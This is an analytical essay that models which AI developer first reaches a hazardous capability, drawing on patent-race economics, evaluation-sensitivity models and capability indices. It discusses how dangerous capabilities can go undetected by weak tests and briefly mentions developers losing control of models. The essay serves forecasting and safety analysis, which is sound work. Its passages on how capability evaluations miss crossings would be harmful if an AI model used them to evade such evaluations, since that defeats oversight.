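# Modelling which AI developer first reaches a hazardous capability

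## What it means to be first to a hazardous capability

A few organisations build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A *developer* is a company or state programme that builds such models and can reach a given capability on its own. A *hazardous capability* is an AI ability that could cause large-scale harm if misused or uncontrolled, such as taking over computer networks unaided. Developers work on similar problems with similar methods, so when one reaches a capability, others will probably reach it later. Researchers have long modelled such races mathematically, first for patents and more recently for AI.

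The identity of the first developer matters because, for a while, only its safeguards limit how the capability is used. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it judged that the model could find unknown software flaws and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI later limited a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Another developer might have sold the same abilities to anyone, or had the model stolen.

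Those safeguards matter less once a second developer reaches the capability with safeguards of its own. Until then, defenders have time to repair what the new capability can break. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, which is some sign that defenders use this time. But a flaw can be disclosed without being repaired, so the spike is weak evidence of how much safer anyone became.

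A race model should therefore predict each developer's *win probability* (the chance that it arrives before all the others), the date of the first arrival, and the *gap* between the first arrival and the second. A model can get one of these right and the rest badly wrong. For example, delaying every developer by a year changes the date but not the win probabilities or the gap. Doubling everyone's speed halves the gap but doesn't change which developer is most likely to arrive first.

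The *threshold* is the stated test or level at which a developer counts as having the capability, for example "builds a working attack on a current web browser without human help". The *arrival time* is the date on which a given developer first crosses the threshold. The *success rate*, which economists call the hazard rate, is the chance per unit of time that a developer crosses the threshold, given that it has not yet done so. A success rate of 0.5 per year means about a 4% chance in the coming month.

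*Independence* is the assumption that learning when one developer reaches the capability gives a forecaster no reason to change the forecast for another. If Google DeepMind reaches it in May and that news changes the forecast for xAI, their arrival times are *correlated*. This can happen even if the two companies never communicate. Suppose the capability is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of two developers has an 80% chance of reaching it this year, or hard, in which case each has a 20% chance. Before any news, each developer's chance is 50%. Once one of them reaches it, the capability is probably easy, and the other's chance rises to 68%.

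### Having it, measuring it, announcing it, releasing it

Which developer is first also depends on which event one counts. A developer can have a model with the capability internally for months before testing for it, and may never release the model. The dates below are invented but plausible.

| Event | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capability internally | January | February |
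| Measures it | May | March |
| Announces it | June | April |
| Releases it | July | Never |

Developer A was first to have the capability and first to release it, but anyone following the news would have thought B was first. By the time B announced the capability in April, both developers already had it, so defenders learned of it too late to use the time when only A had it.

A model can be stolen, or its developer can lose control of it, as soon as the capability arrives internally. Customers can misuse the model only after its release, and defenders usually can't start work until the capability is announced.

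A developer may reach a capability before it releases a model that has it. OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, so OpenAI had that model's capabilities and the public did not. When the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, it described the model as its first *externally released* one to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, leaves open the possibility that an earlier internal model had met the same threshold.

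It is hard to say how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a chart in November 2026 that included some of Anthropic's internal models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed that two of them share dates with public models and differ from those models by about three weeks of progress. This estimate is one reader's inference from a chart whose underlying data Anthropic mostly withheld, and it describes a difference in ability rather than the delay before release.

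### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Even the developer may not know when it first reached the capability. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the evaluators may have asked the wrong question, allowed too little time or given the model poor tools.

*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. It places all dangers on a single scale of severity, on which an AI system has a true but hidden level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test comes back positive. The model assumes no false positives, so tests aimed above the true level always come back negative, and the estimate can match the true level or fall below it but never exceed it.

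How far short it falls depends on the *test sensitivity*, the rate at which tests detect danger around a given level. For the estimate to end up no higher than some level x, every test between x and the true level must have missed. If the sensitivity is a constant k over that stretch, the chance of this is

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−k × (true level − x)).

Where the sensitivity varies, its integral from x up to the true level replaces the product in the exponent.

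In the paper's illustration, the danger of AI systems rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Careful evaluators, whose results fit a sensitivity of k = 2, detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average. Evaluators with a quarter of that sensitivity take about 1.5 steps and have about an 8% chance of missing the crossing altogether (exp(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08). If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if funding for harder tests ran out, the weaker evaluators miss the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold is also in this poorly tested region, both groups miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

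Measured arrivals in a race can therefore come in the wrong order. Suppose developer A crosses half a time step before developer B, but A has the weak tests (k = 0.5) and B has the good ones (k = 2). If the two sets of tests succeed or fail independently, B has about a 62% chance under the formula of detecting its own crossing first, which would make the more diligent developer look more dangerous.

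Competition makes it harder to notice when an AI system crosses the threshold. Bova and colleagues simulate developers that invest in tests early and then cut back as commercial pressure grows. The early tests keep capability estimates accurate until the systems outgrow them. The estimates then start to lag just past the threshold, and the chance of noticing the crossing drops sharply. The simulation's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet determine the sensitivity of real evaluations.

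Real evaluations run into the same trouble. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score cannot show how much further the ability goes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Claude Mythos could complete tasks of about 40 hours half the time, but the longest task in METR's test suite took 30 hours. Scores also depend on the test set-up. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, under the standard rules and 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next.

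The assumption of no false positives needs the most scrutiny. A model trained on a test's answers can pass without having the ability, and OpenAI tested Astra on newly built benchmarks because of this concern. A positive result therefore gives a lower bound on a model's capability only if the answers were not in its training data.

### Turning scores into months

A threshold shows only whether a developer has reached a capability, but forecasters also want to know how far behind the other developers are. They usually measure this with the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score for a model's general capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. No model has been tested on all of them, and old benchmarks are no longer useful for comparing new models once those models all get full marks.

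The solution comes from school examinations, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits one statistical model to all the results at once. Each AI model gets a capability C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. The expected score is

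1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D))),

so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. Models that have taken some of the same benchmarks tie the whole scale together.

Only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the organisation fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and that scores shift a little whenever new data come in. Converting a difference into time requires knowing how fast the frontier, the best score available at each date, is rising. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models are trained to work through a problem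 at length before answering. Models without that training had advanced at 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one point is equivalent to about 26 days.

For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with a score of 157.3, when the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. Dividing the 5.2-point gap by 14 points a year gives a lag of 4.4 months. Looking up when the frontier first passed 157.3 gives the same lag, since GPT-5.4 Pro did so on 5 March.

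The second way, looking up a date, has the advantage of needing only the order of the scores, so stretching the scale does not change the result. Dividing by points per year is suspect if, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, no scale of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale.

The leading models' scores are so close that their order is uncertain. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, a lead of about seven weeks. But the 90% interval around a leading model's score is often about six points wide, or about five months. Those intervals describe each model's position relative to the two models whose scores are fixed, so they are a poor guide to whether one model beats another. Epoch's current method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating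 the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, allows that comparison directly.

The speed may also be out of date. METR's November 2026 report, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The report was about Anthropic, which computes its own version of the index partly from internal benchmarks, so its points are not equivalent to Epoch's. If the whole frontier were now moving at 28 points a year, Astra's seven weeks would shrink to less than four.

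A single developer's speed can also differ from the frontier's. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. Dividing a follower's capability gap by the frontier's speed shows roughly how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level. When the follower will reach the leaders' present level depends on its own speed.

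A developer that leads in general capability may not lead in the hazardous capability. On software engineering alone, Lee's figures put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 167 to 164. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how Epoch had to add 34 of them to build a separate Cyber ECI. A general lead can also depend on which tests an index includes. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* followed a rival ranking, by the firm Artificial Analysis, through three versions in about a week. Fable 5.1 led Astra by five points, then by two, then not at all, although only the choice of tests had changed.

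### Four ways independence fails

The simplest race models treat developers as independent. There are four reasons to doubt that they are, and each changes the predictions in a different way.

*Shared difficulty* is an unknown common to all developers, such as how hard the capability is to reach, and it moves all their arrival times together. In the example of the easy and the hard capability, if the arrival times were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of the two developers arrives within the year and a 25% chance that both do. The shared unknown lowers the chance of at least one arrival to 66% and raises the chance of both to 34%.

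A *shared shock* is a single event, such as a published method or a new chip, that enables several developers to reach the hazardous capability at once. It can shrink the gap between them to almost nothing, even if they were far apart just before.

*Spillovers* are progress that one developer gains from another's work. One route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. OpenAI evidently takes this route seriously, since it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2 Astra. Spillovers help developers who are behind, so the leader reaching a hazardous capability helps the next developer reach it. Spillovers can also be slow. For example, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from the same advance in reasoning training that had helped OpenAI a year earlier.

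Finally, developers react to each other. Bova and colleagues note that a developer that can guess a rival's release date may treat it as a deadline and cut its testing short. A developer that sees it has lost might also give up, or agree with its rivals to slow down. One developer's early arrival can therefore hasten or delay the next.

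## Independent developers with constant success rates

The simplest race model assumes that each developer has a constant success rate and that arrival times are independent, which leaves out all four of these complications. Economists developed it around 1980 to study patents, where the first firm to make an invention collects the reward and the others often get nothing. The model gives each developer's probability of winning, a date for the first arrival and, with one extra assumption, the gap between arrivals.

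### What economists built the model for

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, asked how much competition is best for research. One tradition in economics favours breaking up monopolies. Another, dating back to Joseph Schumpeter, holds that firms innovate because they hope for a temporary monopoly. In Loury's model, several identical firms each make a single up-front investment, which fixes the firm's success rate for the rest of the race. Returns on this investment eventually diminish. The first firm to succeed wins a prize of known value, and one firm's luck has no effect on another's.

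Loury found that when another firm joins, each firm invests less because it has a smaller chance of winning the prize. The first invention still comes sooner on average, since the newcomer adds more than the others cut. Firms also spend more in total than is good for society, because a firm that beats a rival to the prize counts the whole prize as a gain, although society would have had the invention soon anyway.

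*Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes Loury's model so that firms pay for research year by year and stop when one of them wins. An extra rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning the prize, but it also shortens the time the firm expects to keep paying. The second effect is strong enough to reverse Loury's result, so each firm invests more when a rival joins.

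Suppose a third firm joins two others, each firm's success rate is the square root of its spending, there are no other costs and nobody discounts the future. If the first two firms did not react, the average wait for the invention would fall by 33%. Under Loury's assumptions, each firm's success rate drops by 6% and the wait falls by 29%. Under Lee and Wilde's, each firm's success rate rises by 20% and the wait falls by 44%.

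AI developers have both kinds of cost. A data centre is mostly an up-front investment, while salaries and electricity are running costs. But an AI developer is unlikely to stop spending because a rival has reached a hazardous capability, so the saving that Lee and Wilde's result depends on may be small.

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum 1982) lets firms adjust their effort during the race and lets the losers profit from copying the winner. A firm's success rate at any moment is proportional to its current effort, and all firms abandon the project at a fixed date if nobody has succeeded. When a patent gives the winner everything, each firm's effort increases with the number of rivals, as Lee and Wilde also found, and rises as the race goes on. When imitators also profit, every firm puts in less effort, and extra rivals can reduce each firm's effort further, as in Reinganum's example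 of a market that the winner and imitators share equally. The case with imitators is probably closer to the race for a hazardous AI capability, because no patent keeps rivals away from one.

None of these economists set out to predict a gap. In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, the race ends with the first success, and in Reinganum's, imitators copy the invention immediately and for free. Predicting a gap requires the added assumption that the losing developers continue at the same success rates as before.

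### From success rates to odds

Let developer i have a success rate of λi per year. Cut a period of t years into n short slices. The chance that the developer gets through one slice without success is about 1 − λi × t/n, so its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λi × t/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

P(developer i has not arrived by t) = exp(−λi × t).

Arrival times with this property follow an *exponential distribution* with an average of 1/λi. A developer with a success rate of 0.5 per year takes two years on average and has a 61% chance of not having the capability after one year.

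Nobody has arrived by t only if every single developer has failed to arrive. Because the arrival times are independent, the separate probabilities multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents:

P(nobody has arrived by t) = exp(−Λ × t), where Λ = λ1 + λ2 + … + λn.

This formula has the same form as the one for one developer. The time until the first developer succeeds therefore has the same distribution as for a single developer whose success rate is Λ, the sum of all the rates, and it averages 1/Λ years.

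For developer i to win in a tiny interval dt just after t, two things have to happen. Nobody may have arrived before t, which has probability exp(−Λ × t), and developer i must succeed within the interval, which has probability λi × dt. (The chance that two developers succeed in the same tiny interval is negligible.) Adding up all the intervals until t gives a formula that Loury also uses:

P(developer i is first, and arrives by t) = (λi/Λ) × (1 − exp(−Λ × t)).

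If t is very large, the second factor is 1, so the win probability is λi/Λ, the developer's share of the total rate.

The winner's identity is also independent of the date, because the formula's first factor depends only on which developer wins and its second depends only on when. Learning that the capability arrived surprisingly early or late therefore doesn't help identify which developer reached it first.

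In this model, the date when the capability first arrives gives no information about which developer reached it. This contradicts the common reasoning that an early arrival would favour the current leader, while a late one would give the others time to catch up. The result requires the developers' relative rates to stay fixed, so it still holds in Reinganum's race, where all the identical firms speed up together, but fails if one developer speeds up alone.

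### Three developers, then a fourth

Suppose developers A, B and C have success rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 per year. On average, they would take 2, 3.3 and 5 years respectively to reach the capability. Their rates add up to 1, so the first success takes one year on average, half as long as A's average. The chance that at least one developer has succeeded is 8% after one month and 63% after one year, and there is a 5% chance that none has succeeded after three years. A, B and C have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being first.

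The gap depends on who wins. If A wins, only B and C are still trying, with a combined rate of 0.5, and the second arrival takes another two years on average. If B wins, the remaining rate is 0.7 and the average gap is 1.4 years. If C wins, it is 1.25 years. Weighted by the win probabilities, the expected gap is

0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1.43 + 0.2 × 1.25 ≈ 1.7 years.

So the period when only the winner's safeguards matter is longest, on average, when the favourite wins, because the remaining developers are the slower ones.

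Now a fourth developer, D, enters with a success rate of 0.25, and the others carry on as before.

| | A, B and C | With D |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50% | 40% |
| B wins | 30% | 24% |
| C wins | 20% | 16% |
| D wins | – | 20% |
| Average wait for the first arrival | 12 months | 9.6 months |
| Average gap | 20 months | 14 months |

Adding D brings the first arrival forward by a fifth and shortens the gap by about a third. It also cuts every other developer's probability of winning by a fifth, so A is still 5/3 times as likely to win as B. Such equal proportional cuts are implausible in general. A newcomer that hired C's researchers would presumably hurt C the most, but in this model a newcomer can't change anyone else's success rate.

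When one developer speeds up alone, the odds of who wins depend on when the first arrival comes. Of the first three developers, suppose C will open a huge data centre in a year, raising its success rate from 0.2 to 1.2. If the first arrival comes within the year, the odds for A, B and C are still 50%, 30% and 20%. If it comes later, they are 25%, 15% and 60%. C's overall win probability rises from 20% to about 35%. The arrival times are still independent, since C opens its data centre whatever happens to A and B.

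Constant success rates also make the race *memoryless*. If two years pass and nobody arrives, the expected wait is still one year and the odds are still 50%, 30% and 20%. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that what a firm has learned in such a race has no value, since it doesn't improve the firm's later chances. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, argue that it isn't really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead. A has better odds than C only because its success rate is higher, and its odds would be the same if C had started ten years earlier and not yet succeeded. Models in which progress accumulates drop the assumption of constant success rates.

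The forecasts also don't change with news about rivals. When A reaches the capability, B is still 3.3 years away on average and C is still 5 years away, the same as on the first day.

### Why the gap comes out too long

With n developers that each have success rate λ, the first arrival takes 1/(nλ) years on average. Then n − 1 developers remain, so the second arrival takes another 1/((n − 1)λ) years on average. The expected gap between the two arrivals is therefore always longer than the expected wait for the first. It is twice as long with two developers, 25% longer with five, and 11% longer with ten.

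When developers have unequal rates, the expected gap between the first and second successes is also longer than the expected wait for the first, because whichever developer succeeds first, the rest have a lower combined rate than the whole field had. In the example with A, B and C, the expected gap was 1.7 years and the expected wait was one year.

These are averages, and a single race can turn out differently. But the model rarely produces a long wait followed by a short gap. Take a gap no longer than 1/52 of the wait, such as three weeks after three years. If r is the combined rate of the developers that are left, the chance of this is

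(r/52) / (Λ + r/52).

For five equal developers, the chance is 1.5%. Since r is always smaller than Λ, the chance stays below 1/53, or 1.9%, for any number of developers with any success rates. Raising every developer's success rate by the same factor doesn't change the chance, because it shortens the wait and the gap in the same proportion. Yet AI developers have spent years on their models, and the gap was only weeks when AI systems first completed a simulated takeover of a computer network in 2026.

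The model could fit short gaps between developers well if its constant success rates applied only from a later start date. Perhaps the capability was out of reach for years, until computing power and methods were good enough. If three developers then each had a success rate of 5 per year, the first would succeed after three and a half weeks on average, and the second about five weeks later. But a forecaster would need to know the start date. An unknown start date is a difficulty shared by all the developers, so their arrival times are no longer independent.

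A short gap after a long wait can also occur when developers are independent but their success rates change over time. Suppose two developers are each certain to reach the capability during the fourth year, with all dates in that year equally likely and neither date depending on the other. The first then takes three years and four months on average, and the second follows four months later. Rates that start near zero and rise steeply can also shorten the gap. A short gap after a long wait is therefore strong evidence against the model of independent developers with constant rates, but it doesn't prove that developers' progress is linked.

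### Who wins drug patents

The formula for the winner has been easier to compare with real races than the formula for the gap, because patent offices record winners. *Cash Breeds Success* (Schroth and Szalay, 2010) uses the winner formula to estimate how much having more money helps a firm win a drug patent. In the paper's model, firms borrow part of the cost of research from investors who can't check how hard the firms work. The more a firm borrows, the more of the prize it owes investors and the less reason it has to work hard. A firm with more money of its own should therefore have a higher success rate and win more often.

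To turn this into something they could estimate, Schroth and Szalay gave each firm a score, a weighted sum of its cash, its total assets, its earlier patents and a few other characteristics. They took the firm's success rate to be the exponential of its score. The win probability is then

exp(score of firm i) / (sum of exp(score) over all firms in the race),

which statisticians call a *multinomial logit*. The estimation finds the weights that best pick out the actual winners.

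Schroth and Szalay chose drugs because a drug patent shuts rivals out, which makes the winner clear. Their data cover patents granted in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Firms often file several patents on one invention, so Schroth and Szalay counted everything a firm filed in the same week as a single prize. This grouped 77,704 company-owned patents into 37,283 prizes. They could match the winners of 8,399 of these prizes to the published accounts of firms listed on the stock market.

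Patent records don't list the firms that lost a race, so Schroth and Szalay had to reconstruct the field, usually with 14 firms per race. Four were the firms with the most valuable earlier patents among those that the new patent cites. The other ten had the best predicted chances among the firms it doesn't cite. Cause and effect could also be confused, since a firm that expects to do well may hold more cash. They therefore predicted each firm's cash from its accounts of two and three years earlier and from the characteristics of its rivals, and used these predictions to correct the estimates.

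The clearest results come from the most cited quarter of patents, which are probably the most valuable. On average, a firm in one of these races between 1995 and 1999 had an 8% chance of winning. Raising a firm's cash by one standard deviation (a typical difference between firms) added 4.7 percentage points to that chance, and raising its total assets by one standard deviation added 8.3 points, which doubled it. More experience with patents added only 0.8 points.

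The effect of cash varies, however. For the same quarter of patents, it was only 1.3 points in the early 1990s. Among the least cited patents of the late 1970s, firms with more cash and assets were less likely to win, though Schroth and Szalay doubt that firms were racing for many of those patents.

A firm is less likely to win a race when a rival has more cash. The win probabilities have to add up to 100%, so if extra cash raises one firm's chance by 4.7 points, the others lose 4.7 points between them, or about 0.4 points each. The formula would produce this result whenever a firm's own cash helps, so the result is much weaker evidence than the effect of a firm's own cash, although Schroth and Szalay present it as a finding about competition. The data could have shown that cash makes no difference, but the formula doesn't allow a firm to benefit from both its own cash and a rival's.

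The reconstructed field is a more serious problem. Schroth and Szalay concede that a firm with little past success appears in the data when it wins a race, but not when it had a good chance of winning and lost. The data therefore overstate how often such firms win. The accounts also exclude private firms and start-ups, for which shortage of money probably matters more. For AI developers, the study supports the general idea that resources raise the success rate, but its percentages come from large drug companies in the late twentieth century.

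Schroth and Szalay also found signs that firms' efforts are linked. In the most cited races of the late 1990s, a component shared by all firms in the same race accounted for 47% of the variation in research spending that their model explains. They had data only on company-wide budgets, and their method tends to select similar firms, so some of this link may come from that selection. If the link is real, the success rates of rival drug firms rise and fall together.

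The formula for the win probability can still hold when arrival times aren't independent. If an unusually promising field doubles every firm's success rate, both λi and Λ double, and the win probability λi/Λ stays the same. Schroth and Szalay use this to argue that they needn't measure how promising each field was. For the same reason, we can't tell from their data on winners whether arrival times are independent. A common factor of unknown size would not change any of their win probabilities, but it would make both the date of the first arrival and the gap much harder to predict.

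## Races in stages, where past progress counts

If success rates are constant, past work doesn't improve a developer's chances, so nobody can be ahead. A model can make past progress count by splitting the work into steps, or by giving each developer a stock of knowledge that raises its success rate.

### A race to a fixed number of steps

Suppose a developer must complete N steps to reach the capability. For taking over a computer network, the steps might include finding software flaws, turning them into attacks and combining those attacks across many machines. Success rates are constant within each step, and developer A completes three steps a year on average while developer B completes two. A's share of the total rate is 3/5, so it has a 60% chance of completing its next step before B does. That chance is the same after every step, whoever completed it.

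Let P(i, j) be A's win probability when A still needs i steps and B needs j. The next step goes to A or to B, so

P(i, j) = 0.6 × P(i − 1, j) + 0.4 × P(i, j − 1),

where P(0, j) = 1 and P(i, 0) = 0. There is also a shortcut. Imagine that both developers carry on after one has won, until they have completed 2N − 1 steps between them. Only one of them can have N or more of those steps, and that one must be the winner. A's win probability is therefore the chance that at least N of the 2N − 1 steps go to A.

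A then wins 60% of one-step races, 73% of races to five steps and 81% of races to ten. Good and bad luck are more likely to cancel out in a longer race, so the faster developer wins more often.

When past progress counts, one developer can be ahead of another, and the value of its lead depends on how much work remains. If two equally fast developers race to complete five steps, the one that completes the first step has a 64% chance of winning. With the same one-step lead, its chance rises to 75% when it needs one more step and its rival needs two. A slower developer can also be the favourite. If B, the slower developer, needs one step and A needs two, A must complete both before B completes one, so B has a 64% chance of winning.

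The date of the first arrival now helps predict the winner, which it didn't when success rates were constant. In the race to five steps, the odds are about 7.6 to 1 in A's favour if somebody arrives almost immediately, because that requires five quick steps and A is more likely to manage them. The odds fall towards 3 to 2 for a very late arrival. In this model, therefore, an early arrival favours the stronger developer, as is commonly believed.

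Splitting the work into steps also shortens the gap between the first developer and the second. Suppose two equal developers each take three years on average. If the work is a single step, the first developer arrives after 18 months on average and the second follows three years later. With ten steps, the first arrives after about 30 months and the second about 13 months later. An average gap of three weeks would require more than 3,000 steps, so splitting the work into stages is a poor explanation for gaps of only a few weeks.

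### Progress as a trend plus noise

If the steps are small and numerous, progress looks like a steady trend plus random noise. A developer's score rises by v points a year on average. Noise typically moves the score σ points above or below the trend over one year and 2σ points over four years, because the typical deviation grows with the square root of time. The developer reaches the capability when its score first touches the threshold, even if the score dips afterwards.

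For a developer that is d points short of the threshold, the arrival time has an average of d/v and a variance of d × σ²/v³. If the developers' noise is independent and σ isn't too large, A's win probability is approximately

Φ( (dB/vB − dA/vA) / √(dA × σA²/vA³ + dB × σB²/vB³) ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. The numerator is how much later B should arrive on average, and the denominator is the typical random error in that difference.

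In the table, A advances at 14 points a year, the recent speed of the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other numbers are invented. In the rows where A has a head start, B is equally fast but starts 3.5 points (three months) behind. In the rows where A has a speed advantage, B starts level with A but is 10% slower.

| A's advantage | Noise (σ) | A is 28 points from the threshold | A is 56 points from the threshold |
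|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 4 points | 66% | 62% |
| Head start | 2 points | 80% | 73% |
| Speed | 4 points | 64% | 69% |
| Speed | 2 points | 76% | 84% |

More noise helps the underdog in every case. Moving the threshold further away makes the head start less valuable, because B is still only three months behind and random delays have longer to build up. It makes the speed advantage more valuable, because A's lead keeps growing. Knowing who is ahead now is therefore most useful for predicting who will reach the next threshold first, while knowing who is faster matters more for a distant one.

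### When a small lead drives the rival out

In these calculations, developers keep working no matter how far behind they are. Fudenberg and colleagues studied what happens when a firm can quit. In their simplest model, two firms work equally hard, and each firm's success rate rises with the total time it has spent on the project. The firm that starts later always has the lower success rate, though it can still win by luck.

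In one model, the project would be profitable for a single firm, but two firms would both expect to lose money if neither ever quit. The firm that starts later then drops out immediately, however small the other's head start. Even a one-day lead can therefore turn a race with nearly equal odds into a certain win for the leader. This is because the leader will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a rival that won't quit. At that point the follower would still expect a loss, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower has no reason to spend anything in the meantime.

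The follower stays in the race only if it might become the favourite, a change that Fudenberg and colleagues call *leapfrogging*. This can happen when both firms need a preliminary invention before they can start on the final product. A follower that gets lucky and makes this invention first becomes the new leader, and the old leader may then quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may drop out at the start, try for a limited time or stay in the race, although it will usually give up if the leader makes the preliminary invention early.

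Secrecy also allows leapfrogging. In another of their models, firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, and each firm can take one step per period cheaply or two at a higher cost. A follower two or more steps behind quits, but one that is a single step behind may try to catch up before the leader notices.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 0.8 and two steps cost 2. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and tie. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader's second step would be a waste of money. So both firms have to be unpredictable. In the solution, the leader takes two steps 60% of the time and the follower quits 76% of the time, which leaves the follower with about a 5% chance of winning. If neither firm could quit or change its speed,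 the follower would have a 25% chance from the same position.

As the delay shrinks, a smaller deficit is enough to make the follower give up. AI developers keep some of their best models and methods secret, so their rivals face such delays.

The assumption that there isn't room for two firms is harder to apply to AI. Several developers sell similar models, and the second to reach a capability can still earn money from it. Google kept competing when it was behind. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that new Gemini models helped it compete with OpenAI and Anthropic again, and that its parent, Alphabet, was to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other projects. A small start-up with one product and limited funds is more like the firm that drops out.

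### Whether the follower works harder

A follower that doesn't quit may still change its effort. Doraszelski describes both cases in the work of the economists Harris and Vickers. In their 1985 models, a firm's spending determines its progress exactly, and the slightest lead makes the rival quit. In their 1987 model, the time needed for each stage is random, and the follower stays in the race but spends less than the leader. The leader therefore tends to pull further ahead, which economists call *increasing dominance*. One reason is that the prize is worth more to a firm with less work left, so firms spend more as they approach the end.

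The effect on the odds can be large. In the race to five steps between equal developers, the developer that completed the first step had a 64% chance of winning. That chance rises to 72% if whoever is ahead has a 60% chance of completing each next step, and falls to 57% if the follower works harder, so that the leader's chance of completing each next step is 40%.

Doraszelski's model explains why a follower might work harder than the leader. A firm's success rate has two parts, one from its current effort and one from the knowledge it has accumulated. Some of that knowledge is lost over time, for example when staff leave. A firm with a lot of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little, so it can spend less. The follower has less knowledge, so it has to rely on effort.

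In one of his examples, the leader starts with one and a half times the long-run level of knowledge and the follower starts with none. The follower works harder throughout and narrows the gap. The leader has an 86% chance of winning if the race ends almost immediately, and a 72% chance over the whole race. The leader can relax because it remains the favourite despite the follower's extra work.

Doraszelski solved the model for 1,458 combinations of assumptions and discarded a few per cent of the results because of numerical errors. When the success rate rises in proportion to knowledge, the follower always spends more than the leader. When each extra unit of knowledge is worth more than the last, the follower spends more at every point in the race in only 13% of cases. In many of the others, it holds back until it has built up some knowledge.

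Doraszelski's result depends on adding the separate contributions of knowledge and current effort to get the success rate. A firm with enough knowledge would then succeed without further work, which is implausible for an AI developer that still has to train a model. He notes that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to keep working, and the race would move back towards increasing dominance. But he also cites industry evidence that supports his model. In a study of disk drives, for example, the firms behind the market leader were more likely to innovate.

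When firms respond to each other in these ways, their arrival times are no longer independent, even if their luck is. A leader's breakthrough can lengthen the gap by discouraging a follower, who may then arrive later or not at all, or shorten it by provoking the follower to work harder. In one of Doraszelski's examples, firms cut their effort in response to a rival's progress when the prize is small, but increase it when the prize is 100 times larger. If AI developers expect an enormous prize, a rival's success may well speed them up.

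### When AI speeds up AI research

AI models now help their developers build better models, so a developer's past progress can raise its future speed. Whether this feedback makes the leader impossible to catch depends on how one measures the lead.

Let C be a developer's capability, and suppose the developer's speed of progress depends only on C, so that dC/dt = f(C), where f rises with C. If developers A and B have the same f, they follow the same growth curve. If B is three months behind, it reaches every capability threshold three months after A, no matter how sharply the curve bends upwards. This is because B has the same tools at each level as A had, and progresses at the same speed.

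A's lead in capability grows even if B stays three months behind. If A is now advancing at 14 points a year and its speed doubles every year, it leads B by 3.2 points now, 6.4 points in a year and 12.8 points in two years. Defenders still have the same three months before B arrives, although someone watching the scores could conclude that B was dropping out of contention. During those three months, however, A's models outperform B's by a larger margin than before.

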